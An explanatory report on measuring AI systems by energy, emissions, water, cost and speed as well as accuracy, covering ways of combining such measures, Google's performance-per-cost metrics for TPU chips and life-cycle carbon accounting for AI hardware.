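# Scoring AI Systems on Speed, Cost, Carbon, Hardware and Ethics as Well as Accuracy

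## What is measured and how measurements can be combined

Researchers and companies mostly compare artificial intelligence systems by accuracy, the share of test questions a system answers correctly. They run many models (programs that have learned their behaviour from data) on a set of questions called a benchmark and publish the ranking as a leaderboard. A buyer or regulator might also care about how long a model takes to answer, how much it costs, how much electricity it draws, and the greenhouse gas emissions and the use of water and metals that result from its electricity and hardware. A scorecard is a set of measurements of one system on several such qualities. Its makers may report the measurements side by side or merge them into a composite score, a single number or grade.

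Systems with similar accuracy can differ widely on other measures. *Energy and Performance Benchmarking of Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Detection* (2026) compares image models on ultrasound scans. EfficientNetB4 and ConvNeXt-Tiny tied for the highest accuracy, at 88.89%, but EfficientNetB4 produced more emissions than any other model when classifying scans. DeiT had some of the lowest emissions and an accuracy of 86.67%, which means it classified two fewer scans correctly in every ninety. A hospital might well decide that those two scans matter more than any saving in electricity, but it would need both figures to decide. In *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi (2026) trained six widely used neural networks on one classification task and found that accuracy did not rise in proportion to complexity.

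Data centres, which run AI and most other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world consumed that year, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and that their emissions will rise by 70%, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

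### Efficiency as a yardstick

The idea of judging AI research by its cost and emissions took hold in the summer of 2019. That June, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated both for training language models in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). They ran each model for up to a day on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and sampled the power draw. They multiplied the power by the training hours that each model's developers had published, and converted the result into emissions and dollars.

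Strubell and colleagues' most striking example came from machine translation. Google researchers had let a computer search through thousands of possible network designs, and the best one raised the English-to-German score by 0.1, to 29.7 on BLEU, a scale of up to 100 for how closely a translation resembles human ones. Strubell and colleagues estimated that this gain cost at least $150,000 in rented computing. They also estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, compared with 192 pounds for training one large translation model once. The 284-tonne figure became famous, but it is a rough estimate from 2019 and probably high. It assumes that the search ran on GPUs, although the timings used to calculate it came from Google's own chips. In the same table, the search on Google's chips costs about a twentieth as much to rent and has no emissions figure, because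 Google had not published the chips' power draw.

A month later Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, turned the concern into a proposal, which *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published in 2020. They gave the name "Red AI" to research that in effect buys better accuracy with massive computing power. "Green AI" meant research that produces new results without raising the computing cost, and ideally while lowering it. A systematic review that shares the title, *Green AI* (2025), shows later authors still citing that definition as the standard one. Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target of 90% of the papers at ACL (language), 80% at NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% at CVPR (computer vision). They asked authors to print a "price tag" beside the accuracy,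 and broke the price down as follows:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The cost of producing a research result R is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of running the model on one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. Because the factors multiply, a team that doubles the size of its model, doubles its data and tries ten times as many settings raises its cost fortyfold. Accuracy grows far more slowly, since a steady gain has tended to need an exponentially larger model. The formula leaves out the cost of running the finished model for the public, which mattered less in 2019 than it does now.

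Schwartz and colleagues chose to measure the resources an AI system uses by counting floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications, because the count is the same on any machine. They found a fault in each alternative. Emissions depend on the local power supply, so two laboratories doing identical work could report different numbers. Electricity use and running time both depend on the hardware, and running time also changes with whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) doesn't show how much computation the model does with each one.

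That choice suits a reviewer who wants to compare ideas across laboratories, but it suits a buyer less well, because the buyer pays for electricity and hardware. *Greening AI-enabled Systems with Software Engineering* (Cruz, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop with 29 participants, points out that different operations use different amounts of energy, so estimates based on the count alone can mislead. It asks for energy and carbon figures next to accuracy and speed, much as the 2019 request did, and describes standardised energy reporting in the best-known benchmarks and leaderboards as still very limited.

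### From seconds of computing to grams and millilitres

An indicator is a measurable quantity that represents a quality, such as watt-hours per answer for energy use. Most indicators for AI concern inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers, rather than training. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. A task that takes 4,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 4 cents. The two indicators of speed are latency, the time a user waits for a response, and throughput, the work a system completes per second.

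Energy, emissions and water can be calculated from one another by multiplication. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) sets out the usual steps for energy and carbon, and water works in a similar way. Suppose a server draws 3,000 watts and spends ten seconds on a single task. These numbers, like the others here, are invented but plausible.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
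|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 3,000 W × 10 s = 30,000 joules; ÷ 3,600 | 8.33 Wh |
| Energy for the whole building | 8.33 Wh × PUE of 1.2 | 10 Wh |
| Emissions | 0.010 kWh × 400 g CO2e per kWh | 4 g CO2e |
| Water | 0.00833 kWh × WUE of 1.8 litres per kWh | 15 ml |

The first line converts power, the rate at which a machine draws electricity, into energy, which is that rate multiplied by time. People often confuse the two, but drawing less power doesn't always mean using less energy. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) compared runtimes, the software that executes a trained model on a chip, on a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. On one image model, TensorRT drew the most power, 28.3 watts, but used the least energy, 0.065 joules per inference, because it finished so quickly. ONNX Runtime drew the least power, 14.2 watts, but used the most energy,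 4.054 joules, because it took 285.5 milliseconds.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, each watt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 watt-hours for cooling and electrical supply losses. Strubell and colleagues used 1.58, the global average in 2018. Using that figure would raise the example from 10 Wh to about 13 Wh.

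Carbon intensity is the weight of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and CO2e expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Strubell and colleagues used the American average of 0.954 pounds, or about 433 grams, per kilowatt-hour. On a grid that runs almost entirely on hydroelectric, wind or nuclear power, the figure might be 40 grams, and the same model would produce the same answer in ten seconds of computing with 0.4 grams of emissions instead of 4. A comparison in grams can therefore reflect differences in electricity supply rather than differences between models.

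Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a data centre uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, so the calculation multiplies it by 8.33 Wh, not 10 Wh. Using 10 Wh by mistake would give 18 millilitres.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the server handles one task at a time. Real servers process requests in batches, and Kim and colleagues divide the total energy by the number of requests. If eight tasks share those ten seconds, each accounts for 1.25 Wh. Larger batches raise throughput and lower the energy per task, but each user may wait longer, so an operator who promises quick replies uses more electricity per task. A figure for energy per answer is of little use unless its publisher also states how busy the machine was.

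Publishers also differ in how they get the power figure. Kim and colleagues describe tools that estimate it from a chip's specifications and running time, tools that read sensors inside the chip, and physical meters on a server or rack. The chip's sensors miss power used elsewhere in the machine. A meter on the whole building captures all the electricity used but cannot show how much went to any one model. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates how much energy people would save by choosing smaller models of similar ability. Some of its figures are measurements, and the rest come from a curve that relates energy to model size. A scorecard can list both kinds of figure in the same column, where they look equally reliable.

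### What a footprint counts

A footprint needs a functional unit, which is the amount of service it covers, such as one answer or one machine. It also needs a boundary, which defines what it counts and what it leaves out. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of LISA, a language-analysis model. Training the model once took 120 hours of GPU time and about $5 of electricity. The whole project, including crashed runs and 123 rounds of tuning, took 239,942 hours and about $9,870 of electricity. Both sets of figures are accurate for "training LISA", but the wider boundary makes the footprint about 2,000 times larger.

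Two kinds of emissions can fall inside the boundary. Operational emissions, which the table above shows, come from the electricity that runs the equipment. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the equipment and the buildings. Analysts assign embodied emissions to a single task by spreading them over the machine's working life. If making, shipping and scrapping the server emits 3,000 kilograms of CO2e and the server runs continuously for five years, each ten-second task carries about 0.19 grams of embodied emissions, compared with 4 grams of operational emissions. Kim and colleagues note that many studies find operational emissions to be dominant. However, the balance depends on the grid. At 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same 0.19 grams would make up almost a third of the total. If the server sat idle half the time, the embodied emissions per task would double.

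Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is the standard method of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Google has used it to count the carbon emitted over the life of its AI chips. A full assessment also covers water, land, toxic substances and the depletion of resources, so it needs far more data than a carbon footprint. The result depends heavily on which processes are counted.

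Training is hard to account for because it happens once, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. In the experiment by Garrab and colleagues, training caused most of the emissions, whereas Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may take more than 90% of the computing for large language models. The two results are compatible because a laboratory network classifies one test set and stops, while a popular chatbot handles billions of requests. Cruz and colleagues propose treating training energy like a capital expense and dividing it by the expected number of uses, though the actual number is unknown when the model is released. A training run of one million kilowatt-hours adds 1 Wh to each answer if the model gives a billion answers, and 10 Wh if it gives a hundred million.

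Even a perfect figure per answer doesn't account for how many answers people ask for. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, but the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. More people were using AI, and they were using it for tasks that take more energy. Video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads to more use, which cancels some or all of the saving. The IEA's figures are consistent with a rebound effect but don't establish one, since new users and new abilities would have raised demand even without the efficiency gains.

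Carbon and water belong only to the environmental pillar of sustainability. The usual scheme, which Garrab and colleagues follow, also has an economic and a social pillar. Price and speed fit under the economic pillar. The social pillar includes fairness, working conditions and access to the technology, and good indicators for it are much harder to find. Some measurements bear on more than one pillar. Strubell and colleagues worried about cost largely because it shut out university researchers. They calculated that buying the hardware for the LISA project would have cost $145,000, about half the on-demand price of renting it, which is an argument for shared public computing centres.

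### Ways to combine measurements

Side-by-side reporting gives every measurement its own column and unit and leaves the choice to the reader. It keeps all the information and roughly matches the Green AI proposal. But few people can take in a table of twenty models and eight columns, and those who quote it will tend to pick the column that suits them.

A ratio divides one measurement by another. Garrab and colleagues compute emissions per accuracy point, and other common ratios are accuracy per watt-hour and cost per correct answer. The division sets a trade-off even though nobody has chosen any weights: halving the emissions counts exactly as much as doubling the accuracy. A model that scores 30% and emits 1 gram gets 0.033 grams per point, three times better than a model that scores 90% and emits 9 grams. Whether that makes sense depends on the use. If a user can spot a wrong answer and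 try again, with the same chance of success each time, then energy divided by accuracy is the average energy spent to get a right answer. If wrong answers go unnoticed, the ratio can favour a model that uses little energy but is often wrong.

With a gate, a system must meet a minimum on one quality before its other measurements count. Suppose we choose the breast-scan model with the lowest emissions among those that pass an accuracy gate. If the gate is 88.89%, only the two leading models pass, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is chosen. If it is 86%, DeiT also passes and has the lowest emissions of the three. A gate stops a model from making up for poor accuracy with very low emissions. But it also rejects a system just below the minimum, however good its other measurements are, and the choice depends almost entirely on where the minimum is set.

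A weighted sum combines all the measurements into a single number. Seconds, cents and grams can't be added together, so the first step is normalisation, which rescales the measurements to a common scale, often from 0 for the worst system to 1 for the best. Each rescaled measurement is then multiplied by a weight, its share of the composite score, and the results are added. AI-CARE and SAFIA are two published formulas for a single score. A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a good result on one quality makes up for a bad result on another. Some users will want this, but others will find it absurd that low water use can offset wrong medical advice.

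People argue mostly about the weights, but normalisation can matter as much. Suppose three models answer in 1, 2 and 3 seconds, which gives them scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the 0-to-1 scale. If we add a fourth model that takes 11 seconds, the original three score 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Their speeds haven't changed, but the gaps between their speed scores are a fifth of what they were, so the other qualities will largely determine how they rank.

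The Pareto front compares systems without weights or rescaling. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. EfficientNetB4 is off the front because ConvNeXt-Tiny has the same accuracy and lower emissions, so no set of priorities on those two qualities could justify choosing it. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* applies the same test to runtimes that gain speed by calculating less precisely, since some of them lose accuracy. The front does not choose among the systems that remain, and it removes fewer systems as more qualities are added, because a system that is the outright best on any one quality always stays on it.

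A label turns measurements into a grade, such as a star rating or the letter on a refrigerator's energy label. One of the other methods must first combine the measurements, and the label hides those details. This makes it simple to read but can mislead, because systems in the same band look equal when they are not, and two nearly identical systems on either side of a boundary look different. Bands also become outdated as products improve. The European Union had to redraw its appliance labels in 2021, after so many products had reached the top that the scale ran to A+++. If energy per AI task really falls tenfold in a year, the bands on an AI label would need redrawing much more often.

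### Three invented models

The methods are easier to compare on one small set of numbers. Here are three imaginary models that attempt the same tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Energy per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 Wh | 4 cents |
| B | 80% | 2 Wh | 1 cent |
| C | 60% | 0.5 Wh | 2 cents |

A is the most accurate, B has the lowest price and C uses the least energy. C can cost twice as much as B while using a quarter of the electricity because the price also has to cover chips, staff and as much profit as the provider thinks customers will pay. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American average that Strubell and colleagues used, the electricity for one of C's tasks costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

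## Google's five measures of performance per cost

An AI provider's choice of chips and where to run them determines much of the speed, cost and emissions of its answers. Buyers have usually compared chips by top speed divided by price. *New Computer Evaluation Metrics for a Changing World*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, still divides performance by cost but changes how it measures each in stages, which gives five measures. Its example compares version 3 of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip in use since 2018, with version 4, in use since 2020. The speeds come from the chip designers' paper, *TPU v4* by Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), while the prices and running costs are assumptions.

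### From top speed to useful work

The first measure is peak performance per purchase price. Peak performance is the number of floating-point operations a chip could do each second if all its parts were always busy. TPU v4 reaches 275 trillion, which is 2.24 times the 123 trillion of TPU v3. If a TPU v4 costs 1.2 times as much as a TPU v3, its peak performance per dollar is 2.24 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.9, times as high.

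Anyone can work out peak performance from a specification sheet, but it predicts real speed badly. Jouppi and colleagues compared TPU v4 with the IPU Bow, a chip from the British company Graphcore. TPU v4 has only 1.1 times the peak speed, yet it ran two standard tests 4.3 to 4.5 times as fast in systems of equal size. Nvidia's A100 has a higher peak speed than TPU v4 but was slower on the same tests. A chip with fast arithmetic still has to wait for its memory and for the other chips. The purchase price is also an incomplete measure of cost, because it leaves out everything the owner pays afterwards.

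Benchmark performance per total cost of ownership (TCO) deals with both faults. The benchmark here is MLPerf, an industry suite that times standard AI jobs. The cost becomes:

TCO = purchase price + OpEx over N years

OpEx, or operational expenditure, covers data-centre space and electricity, including the electricity used for cooling and power distribution. The choice of N, the number of years a server is kept, greatly affects how much of TCO comes from OpEx. Companies used to replace servers after about three years and now keep them for perhaps six to eight, because new ones run most software only slightly faster. If a server costs $10,000 to buy and $2,000 a year to run, running costs make up 38% of its TCO over three years and 62% over eight.

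For the TPUs, the Communications of the ACM article assumes that version 4 costs 0.8 times as much to run, since it draws less power on average, and that price and OpEx each make up half of the TCO. The cost ratio is then 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. The higher price and lower OpEx cancel out, so the gain in performance per TCO equals the MLPerf speed ratio of 3.14. The article gives 3.2, so the cost ratio was probably slightly under 1 before rounding.

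Jouppi and colleagues warn that benchmarks become less useful over time. Once the results affect sales, engineers start tuning their products for the test, and the gains may never reach real programs. Unless the test is updated often, it stops predicting much. Their cautionary examples include Linpack and SPEC2017, two long-established speed tests. Their own figures also give reason to distrust benchmarks. TPU v4 is 3.14 times as fast as TPU v3 on MLPerf but only 2.10 times as fast at training the models Google uses in production. Tuning need not be the reason, because the jobs differ. They report that MLPerf's recommendation model has fewer than 2 million parameters outside its lookup tables, while one of Google's has 137 million.

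The third measure therefore replaces the benchmark with goodput on the buyer's real workload. In networking, goodput is the data delivered, excluding overheads and repeats. For computers, it means throughput minus the work lost to idle machines, failures and repeats. Training a large model can lose a lot of throughput this way. Thousands of chips compute one step, exchange results and wait for the slowest. When a machine fails, the job returns to its last checkpoint (a saved copy of its progress) and repeats the work done since.

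TPU v4 loses less because its racks connect through optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light and can route around a failed machine. The article assumes that this raises goodput by a further factor of 1.2, so the advantage per TCO is 2.10 × 1.2 ÷ 1.0, or 2.5. That is lower than the benchmark figure, and this is the only one of the four changes of measure that makes the new chip look worse.

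The factor of 1.2 for the switches doesn't count the same gain twice, because Jouppi and colleagues took the 2.10 from small systems, such as those with 32 chips, which don't use the switches. But the benefit of the switches varies with the size of the job and the reliability of the machines, which a single number doesn't capture. Without the switches, the host computers that control the chips must be available 99.9% of the time for large jobs to get reasonable goodput, while 99.0% is enough for most job sizes with them.

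Google has since worked out how to measure goodput across its whole stock of TPUs. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three fractions:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of total chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that time that produces saved progress. Work done between the last checkpoint and a crash counts for nothing.
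- Program goodput is the ideal running time divided by the actual one.

If the three fractions were 95%, 80% and 50%, their product would be 38%. Speeding up a program can lower its runtime goodput even as the product rises, because loading and saving take up a larger share of a shorter job.

Goodput is the most faithful of the performance measures, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check because it depends on the operator's own logs. Goodput results also go out of date as the workload changes. Recurrent networks, an older design for text and speech, accounted for 21% of TPU v3 use in April 2019 and 2% of training on TPU v4 in October 2022. A chip that Google chose for its 2019 workload could have been a poor choice three years later.

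### Power and carbon

TCO includes the cost of data-centre space, which assumes that the owner can always get more of it. Sometimes the owner cannot get more quickly at any price, because the local utility has no spare power or planning rules forbid construction. The fourth measure therefore divides goodput by the power available to the data centre.

If a building can draw 10 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.25, its computers can use 8 megawatts. Thermal design power (TDP) is the most heat a computer's cooling can handle, and operators treat it as the most power the machine will draw. If each server has a TDP of 1,000 watts, a cautious operator installs 8,000 of them. But servers rarely all run near their TDP at once, so an operator who budgets 800 watts for each can install 10,000. This is called oversubscription. The servers could in theory draw 10 megawatts, so the operator needs a way to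 slow some of them down when their total draw nears 8 megawatts.

Google has long thought this way. Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, pointed out that building a data centre's power capacity can cost about as much as the electricity it later uses, which is a strong reason to run it nearly full. The Communications of the ACM article adds that slowing down is much easier for training and bulk jobs than for services with users waiting. That is probably right, but training jobs have to slow down fast, because thousands of chips compute and wait in step and their power peaks coincide. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

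The fifth measure, goodput per CO2e, accounts for how electricity is generated, whereas dividing by power treats a megawatt from a coal plant the same as one from a dam. The world's grids emit an average of 475 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, while a site with solar or wind power can get below 60 and one that relies on coal can exceed 700. The measure should also include embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware, but manufacturers rarely publish them, and the few estimates range from 1 to 4 tonnes per server.

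| Measure | How the ratio arises | TPU v4's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per price | 2.24 ÷ 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Benchmark per TCO | 3.14 ÷ about 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Goodput per TCO | 2.10 × 1.2 ÷ about 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Goodput per data-centre power | 2.52 × number of TPU v4s that fit in one TPU v3's share of power | 6.0 |
| Goodput per CO2e | 2.52 × saving in energy × cleaner electricity | 25.9 |

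### How much of the gain belongs to the chip

The article doesn't print the power and grid figures behind the last two results, but readers can work backwards from them. An advantage of 6.0 means that about 2.4 TPU v4s fit into the power allocated to one TPU v3. Jouppi and colleagues measured average power of 170 watts for TPU v4 and 220 for TPU v3. By that measure, only about 1.3 would fit, and the advantage would be about 3.3. This estimate is rough because the measurements cover the chip and its memory but not the rest of the server. The remaining factor of 1.8 seems to come mostly from the accounting, because the example oversubscribes power for TPU v4 but gives TPU v3 a standard allocation. If an operator oversubscribed power for TPU v3 too, most of that factor would vanish.

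Electricity supply can explain the carbon result. Oversubscription can't, because extra servers add work and emissions together. Multiplying the 3.3 by 475 and dividing by 60 gives about 26, almost exactly the published figure. This may not be the original calculation, since the article's table calls the measure "operational" CO2e while its text also mentions embodied carbon. But the text places the TPU v4s near green energy and the TPU v3s in an average location, and that difference contributes a factor of nearly 8. If the sites were swapped, the TPU v3 would do 2.4 times as much work per gram as the TPU v4.

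Jouppi and colleagues found a similar result when they compared TPU v4 in Google's cloud with a rival chip in an average company's own data centre. They estimated that operational emissions were 18.3 times lower with TPU v4. Cleaner electricity accounts for a factor of 6.4, the better chip for a factor of 2, and a lower PUE for the rest.

The combined figure is a score for a deployment, which is useful to a company that picks its chips and its site together. But the heading "TPU v4 vs. TPU v3" could lead readers to mistake it for a score for a chip.

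The hypothetical prices are a smaller problem. Google used its TPUs itself instead of selling them, so they had no market price. The article justifies the price ratio of 1.2 by the new chip's larger size, which is odd, because Jouppi and colleagues list TPU v4 at under 600 square millimetres and v3 at under 700. TPU v4 does have more than twice as many transistors. If it cost twice as much as v3, peak performance per price would fall to 1.1 and goodput per TCO to 1.8. TPU v4 would have to cost more than four times as much as v3 before v3 came out ahead on goodput per TCO, so the direction of that result is safe, though its size is a guess.

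The article also cites PUE as an example of what a new metric can do. It says PUE fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.1 at cloud providers by 2022, which cut the overhead fifteenfold. Jouppi and colleagues give 2.50 as the worldwide average in 2008, and that average had since fallen only to 1.57, so the fifteenfold cut compares the average data centre then with the best ones now. Google's own overhead fell from 21% to 10%, which is a real improvement but doesn't show that the metric caused it.

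### Three models, different winners

The same reasoning applies to the three invented models if we count only correct answers as useful work and use the price per task in place of TCO. The last column assumes a grid carbon intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

| Model | Correct answers per dollar | Per kilowatt-hour | Per kilogram of CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.5 | 90 | 225 |
| B | 80 | 400 | 1,000 |
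| C | 30 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

B gives the most correct answers for the money. C gives the most per unit of electricity, so a company with a fixed power supply would get the most correct answers from C, although four in ten of C's answers are wrong. C also gives the most per kilogram of carbon if all three systems run on the same grid. If only B moved to a grid that emits 40 grams of carbon per kilowatt-hour, it would give 10,000 correct answers per kilogram, more than three times as many as C.

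### When electricity is scarcer than money

The most important measure depends on what the operator is short of, and recent evidence favours the article's emphasis on power. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), lists six bottlenecks for new data centres. Four concern electricity (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines) and two concern chips (memory and advanced packaging). Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production, but the agency's central forecast for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025 because the equipment and connections can't keep up. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects in connection queues, though that total includes wind and solar farms and storage as well as data centres.

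*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to the right places. One campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, will need 1.2 gigawatts at its peak.

Money still matters. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) lists rapidly rising lifetime cost as a constraint alongside power, cooling and water. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, and expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. While chips are scarce, some operators will care most about goodput per chip, which is not one of the five measures.

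The article does not combine its five measures into a single score. It recommends that architects optimise goodput per TCO, per data-centre power and per CO2e together, but gives no weights and no rule for cases where the three conflict. Its example doesn't show how to resolve a conflict, because TPU v4 wins on every measure. Conflicts arise in practice. Slow grid connections are pushing American developers to build gas-fired power stations on site, which the IEA estimates must be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve. A developer who does this gets more computing power than the grid would allow, at extra cost and with emissions well above those of a wind-powered site.

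## Google's carbon count over the life of its AI chips

The fifth of Google's measures, goodput per CO2e, needs a figure for the emissions from making the hardware. Outsiders have to estimate what manufacturers keep private, and their estimates can be far off. *Efficiency Is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper in which David Patterson, a Google engineer, and others later argued that Strubell and colleagues' estimate of 284 tonnes for the machine-translation search was about 88 times too high, which would put the true figure near 3 tonnes.

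In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu, Patterson and colleagues at Google (2025) used the company's own records to count the carbon emissions of five versions of its TPU chip, from raw materials to disposal.

### One AI computer over six years

Schneider and colleagues followed ISO 14040 and 14044, the international standards for life-cycle assessment. Under these standards, an analyst defines the functional unit and the boundary, lists the materials and energy used within that boundary, and then converts the list into environmental effects. The team calculated only greenhouse gas emissions, so their results have no figures for water, metals or pollution.

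Google's researchers use one AI computer as their functional unit. It consists of one or more trays of TPUs and a host, the ordinary server that feeds them data. The researchers assume the computer works for six years, and they add a share of the emissions from constructing the data centre to the computer's embodied emissions.

To estimate operational emissions, Google measures the power used by TPU machines running in its data centres, adds the electricity for cooling, and multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of its electricity. These measurements are better evidence than the wattage on a specification sheet.

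The count includes only the hardware in the trays. It excludes racks, shelves, network equipment and separate storage machines, all of which a large training run needs, so the totals are somewhat too low. Leaving them out also favours chips that depend on elaborate networks. For example, TPU v4's optical switches lower the emissions per calculation by keeping more chips at work, but the count excludes the emissions from making and powering the switches.

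### Emissions per calculation

Schneider and colleagues express the result as compute carbon intensity (CCI):

CCI = (embodied emissions + operational emissions) ÷ calculations used

CCI is measured in grams of CO2e per 10^18 floating-point operations. Only operations the chips actually performed count, so idle time raises a chip's CCI.

| Chip | Embodied | Operational | Total (g CO2e per 10^18 operations) |
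|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 79 | 263 | 342 |
| TPU v5p | 58 | 225 | 283 |

A job's carbon footprint is the chip's CCI multiplied by the number of operations in the job. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 314,000 units of 10^18. On TPU v4, that would emit 314,000 × 342 grams, or 107 tonnes. On TPU v5p, it would emit 89 tonnes, which is 17% less. Both figures assume that the job keeps the chips as busy as Google's average job does.

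Google's CCI counts only the operations its chips actually perform, which makes it many times higher than a figure based on peak speed would be, and much more useful to a buyer. At the 135 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour that Google used, TPU v4's 263 operational grams correspond to about 1.95 kWh. A TPU v4 running at its peak of 275 trillion operations a second would need only an hour to do 10^18 of them, and at the average of 170 watts that Jouppi and colleagues measured, it would use 0.17 kWh. The host and the cooling must explain part of that elevenfold gap, but most of it probably comes from chips doing far fewer calculations than they could because they are waiting for data or for work.

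The result also depends on the assumed six-year life. If Google retired its TPU v4s after three years, the embodied part would double from 79 to 158 grams, and its share of the total would rise from 23% to 38%. The true rise would be a little smaller, since the building outlasts the computers. Operators now keep ordinary servers for about six years, but nobody has yet run most of these chips for that long.

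### The same electricity at 366 grams or 135

Google's operational figure depends on how it measures the carbon intensity of its electricity. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for reporting corporate emissions, provides two methods. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the machine runs, which for Google in 2023 was 366 grams per kilowatt-hour. Market-based accounting counts the power the company has contracted to buy, which lowered the figure to 135 grams.

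The market-based method relies on certificates, which Patterson explains in an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. Each megawatt-hour of renewable power creates one certificate, and whoever holds it may count a megawatt-hour of their own consumption as clean. A company can buy the certificate with the power or on its own, even from a wind farm that is far away on the same continent and generated the power at another time of year. Patterson prefers a method that credits clean power only if it reaches the company's local grid in the same hour the company uses electricity. Under that rule, Google's 2023 figure would have been 212 grams.

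Embodied emissions stay the same whichever method a company picks for its own electricity, so the choice changes their share. Scaling TPU v4's 263 grams in proportion gives:

| Accounting method | Grams per kWh | Operational CCI | Total CCI | Embodied share | GPT-3 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based | 135 | 263 | 342 | 23% | 107 t |
| Hourly and local | 212 | 413 | 492 | 16% | 155 t |
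| Location-based | 366 | 713 | 792 | 10% | 249 t |

Moving GPT-3 from TPU v4 to v5p lowers its CCI by 17%. The CCI in the top row of the table is 57% lower than in the bottom row, with no change in the data centre, so two companies could run identical chips on the same grid and publish CCIs that differ by a factor of two.

Patterson criticises companies that rely on certificates bought separately from the power. In 2023 such certificates covered 53% of Microsoft's energy use, and its electricity emissions were 8.1 million tonnes by the location-based method but 0.4 million by the market-based method. Google bought none, and its figures were 9.3 million and 3.4 million. Patterson has an interest here, because the practice makes Google's rivals look cleaner than Google. But the hourly method he recommends would raise Google's 2023 figure by more than half, and he cites several academic studies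 which found that hourly, local matching speeds up the building of clean power.

The accounting also helps explain a disagreement about where AI's emissions come from. A 2021 conference paper concluded from company reports that most of the big cloud firms' emissions come from construction and hardware, but Schneider and colleagues found that operation causes 70% to 90% of an AI computer's lifetime emissions. Certificates reduce the operational emissions shown in many company reports. Those reports also include offices and consumer devices, and they count a machine's embodied emissions in full in the year of purchase, while a life-cycle assessment spreads them over the years of use. The life-cycle finding is the better guide for choosing a chip. Patterson reports that operation would still cause 40% to 50% of total emissions even if 90% of data-centre energy were carbon-free.

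### Ironwood, and a busier TPU v5e

*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026), which Google published in April, reports that the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has a CCI 3.7 times lower than TPU v5p's. Each Ironwood chip did five times as many operations as a v5p in Google's data centres, while its energy use and manufacturing emissions grew much less. The paper's shares for embodied emissions (23% market-based, 8% location-based) imply a market-based total of about 74 grams, of which perhaps 17 are embodied.

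The update also shows that a chip's CCI can change long after the chip is made. In the 2025 study, TPU v5e had a CCI of 398 grams, worse than the older v4. That fell 43%, to 228, in the fifteen months to January 2026. The CCI of Trillium, the sixth generation, fell 20%, from 156 to 125. The chips themselves had not changed, and Huang and Patterson attribute v5e's fall to a 72% rise in average utilisation. Spreading the same emissions over 1.72 times as many operations would cut CCI by 42%, close to the reported fall.

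The fit is closer than expected, because a busier chip draws more power, which should have raised emissions per chip and offset part of the gain. Cleaner purchased power may have made up the difference. The update uses Google's average carbon intensity for 2024, when the company's electricity demand rose 27% and its electricity-related emissions fell 12%. That implies about 30% less carbon per kilowatt-hour under market-based accounting. If the 2025 study used only 2023 factors for v5e, part of the improvement came from Google's power contracts, not its scheduling.

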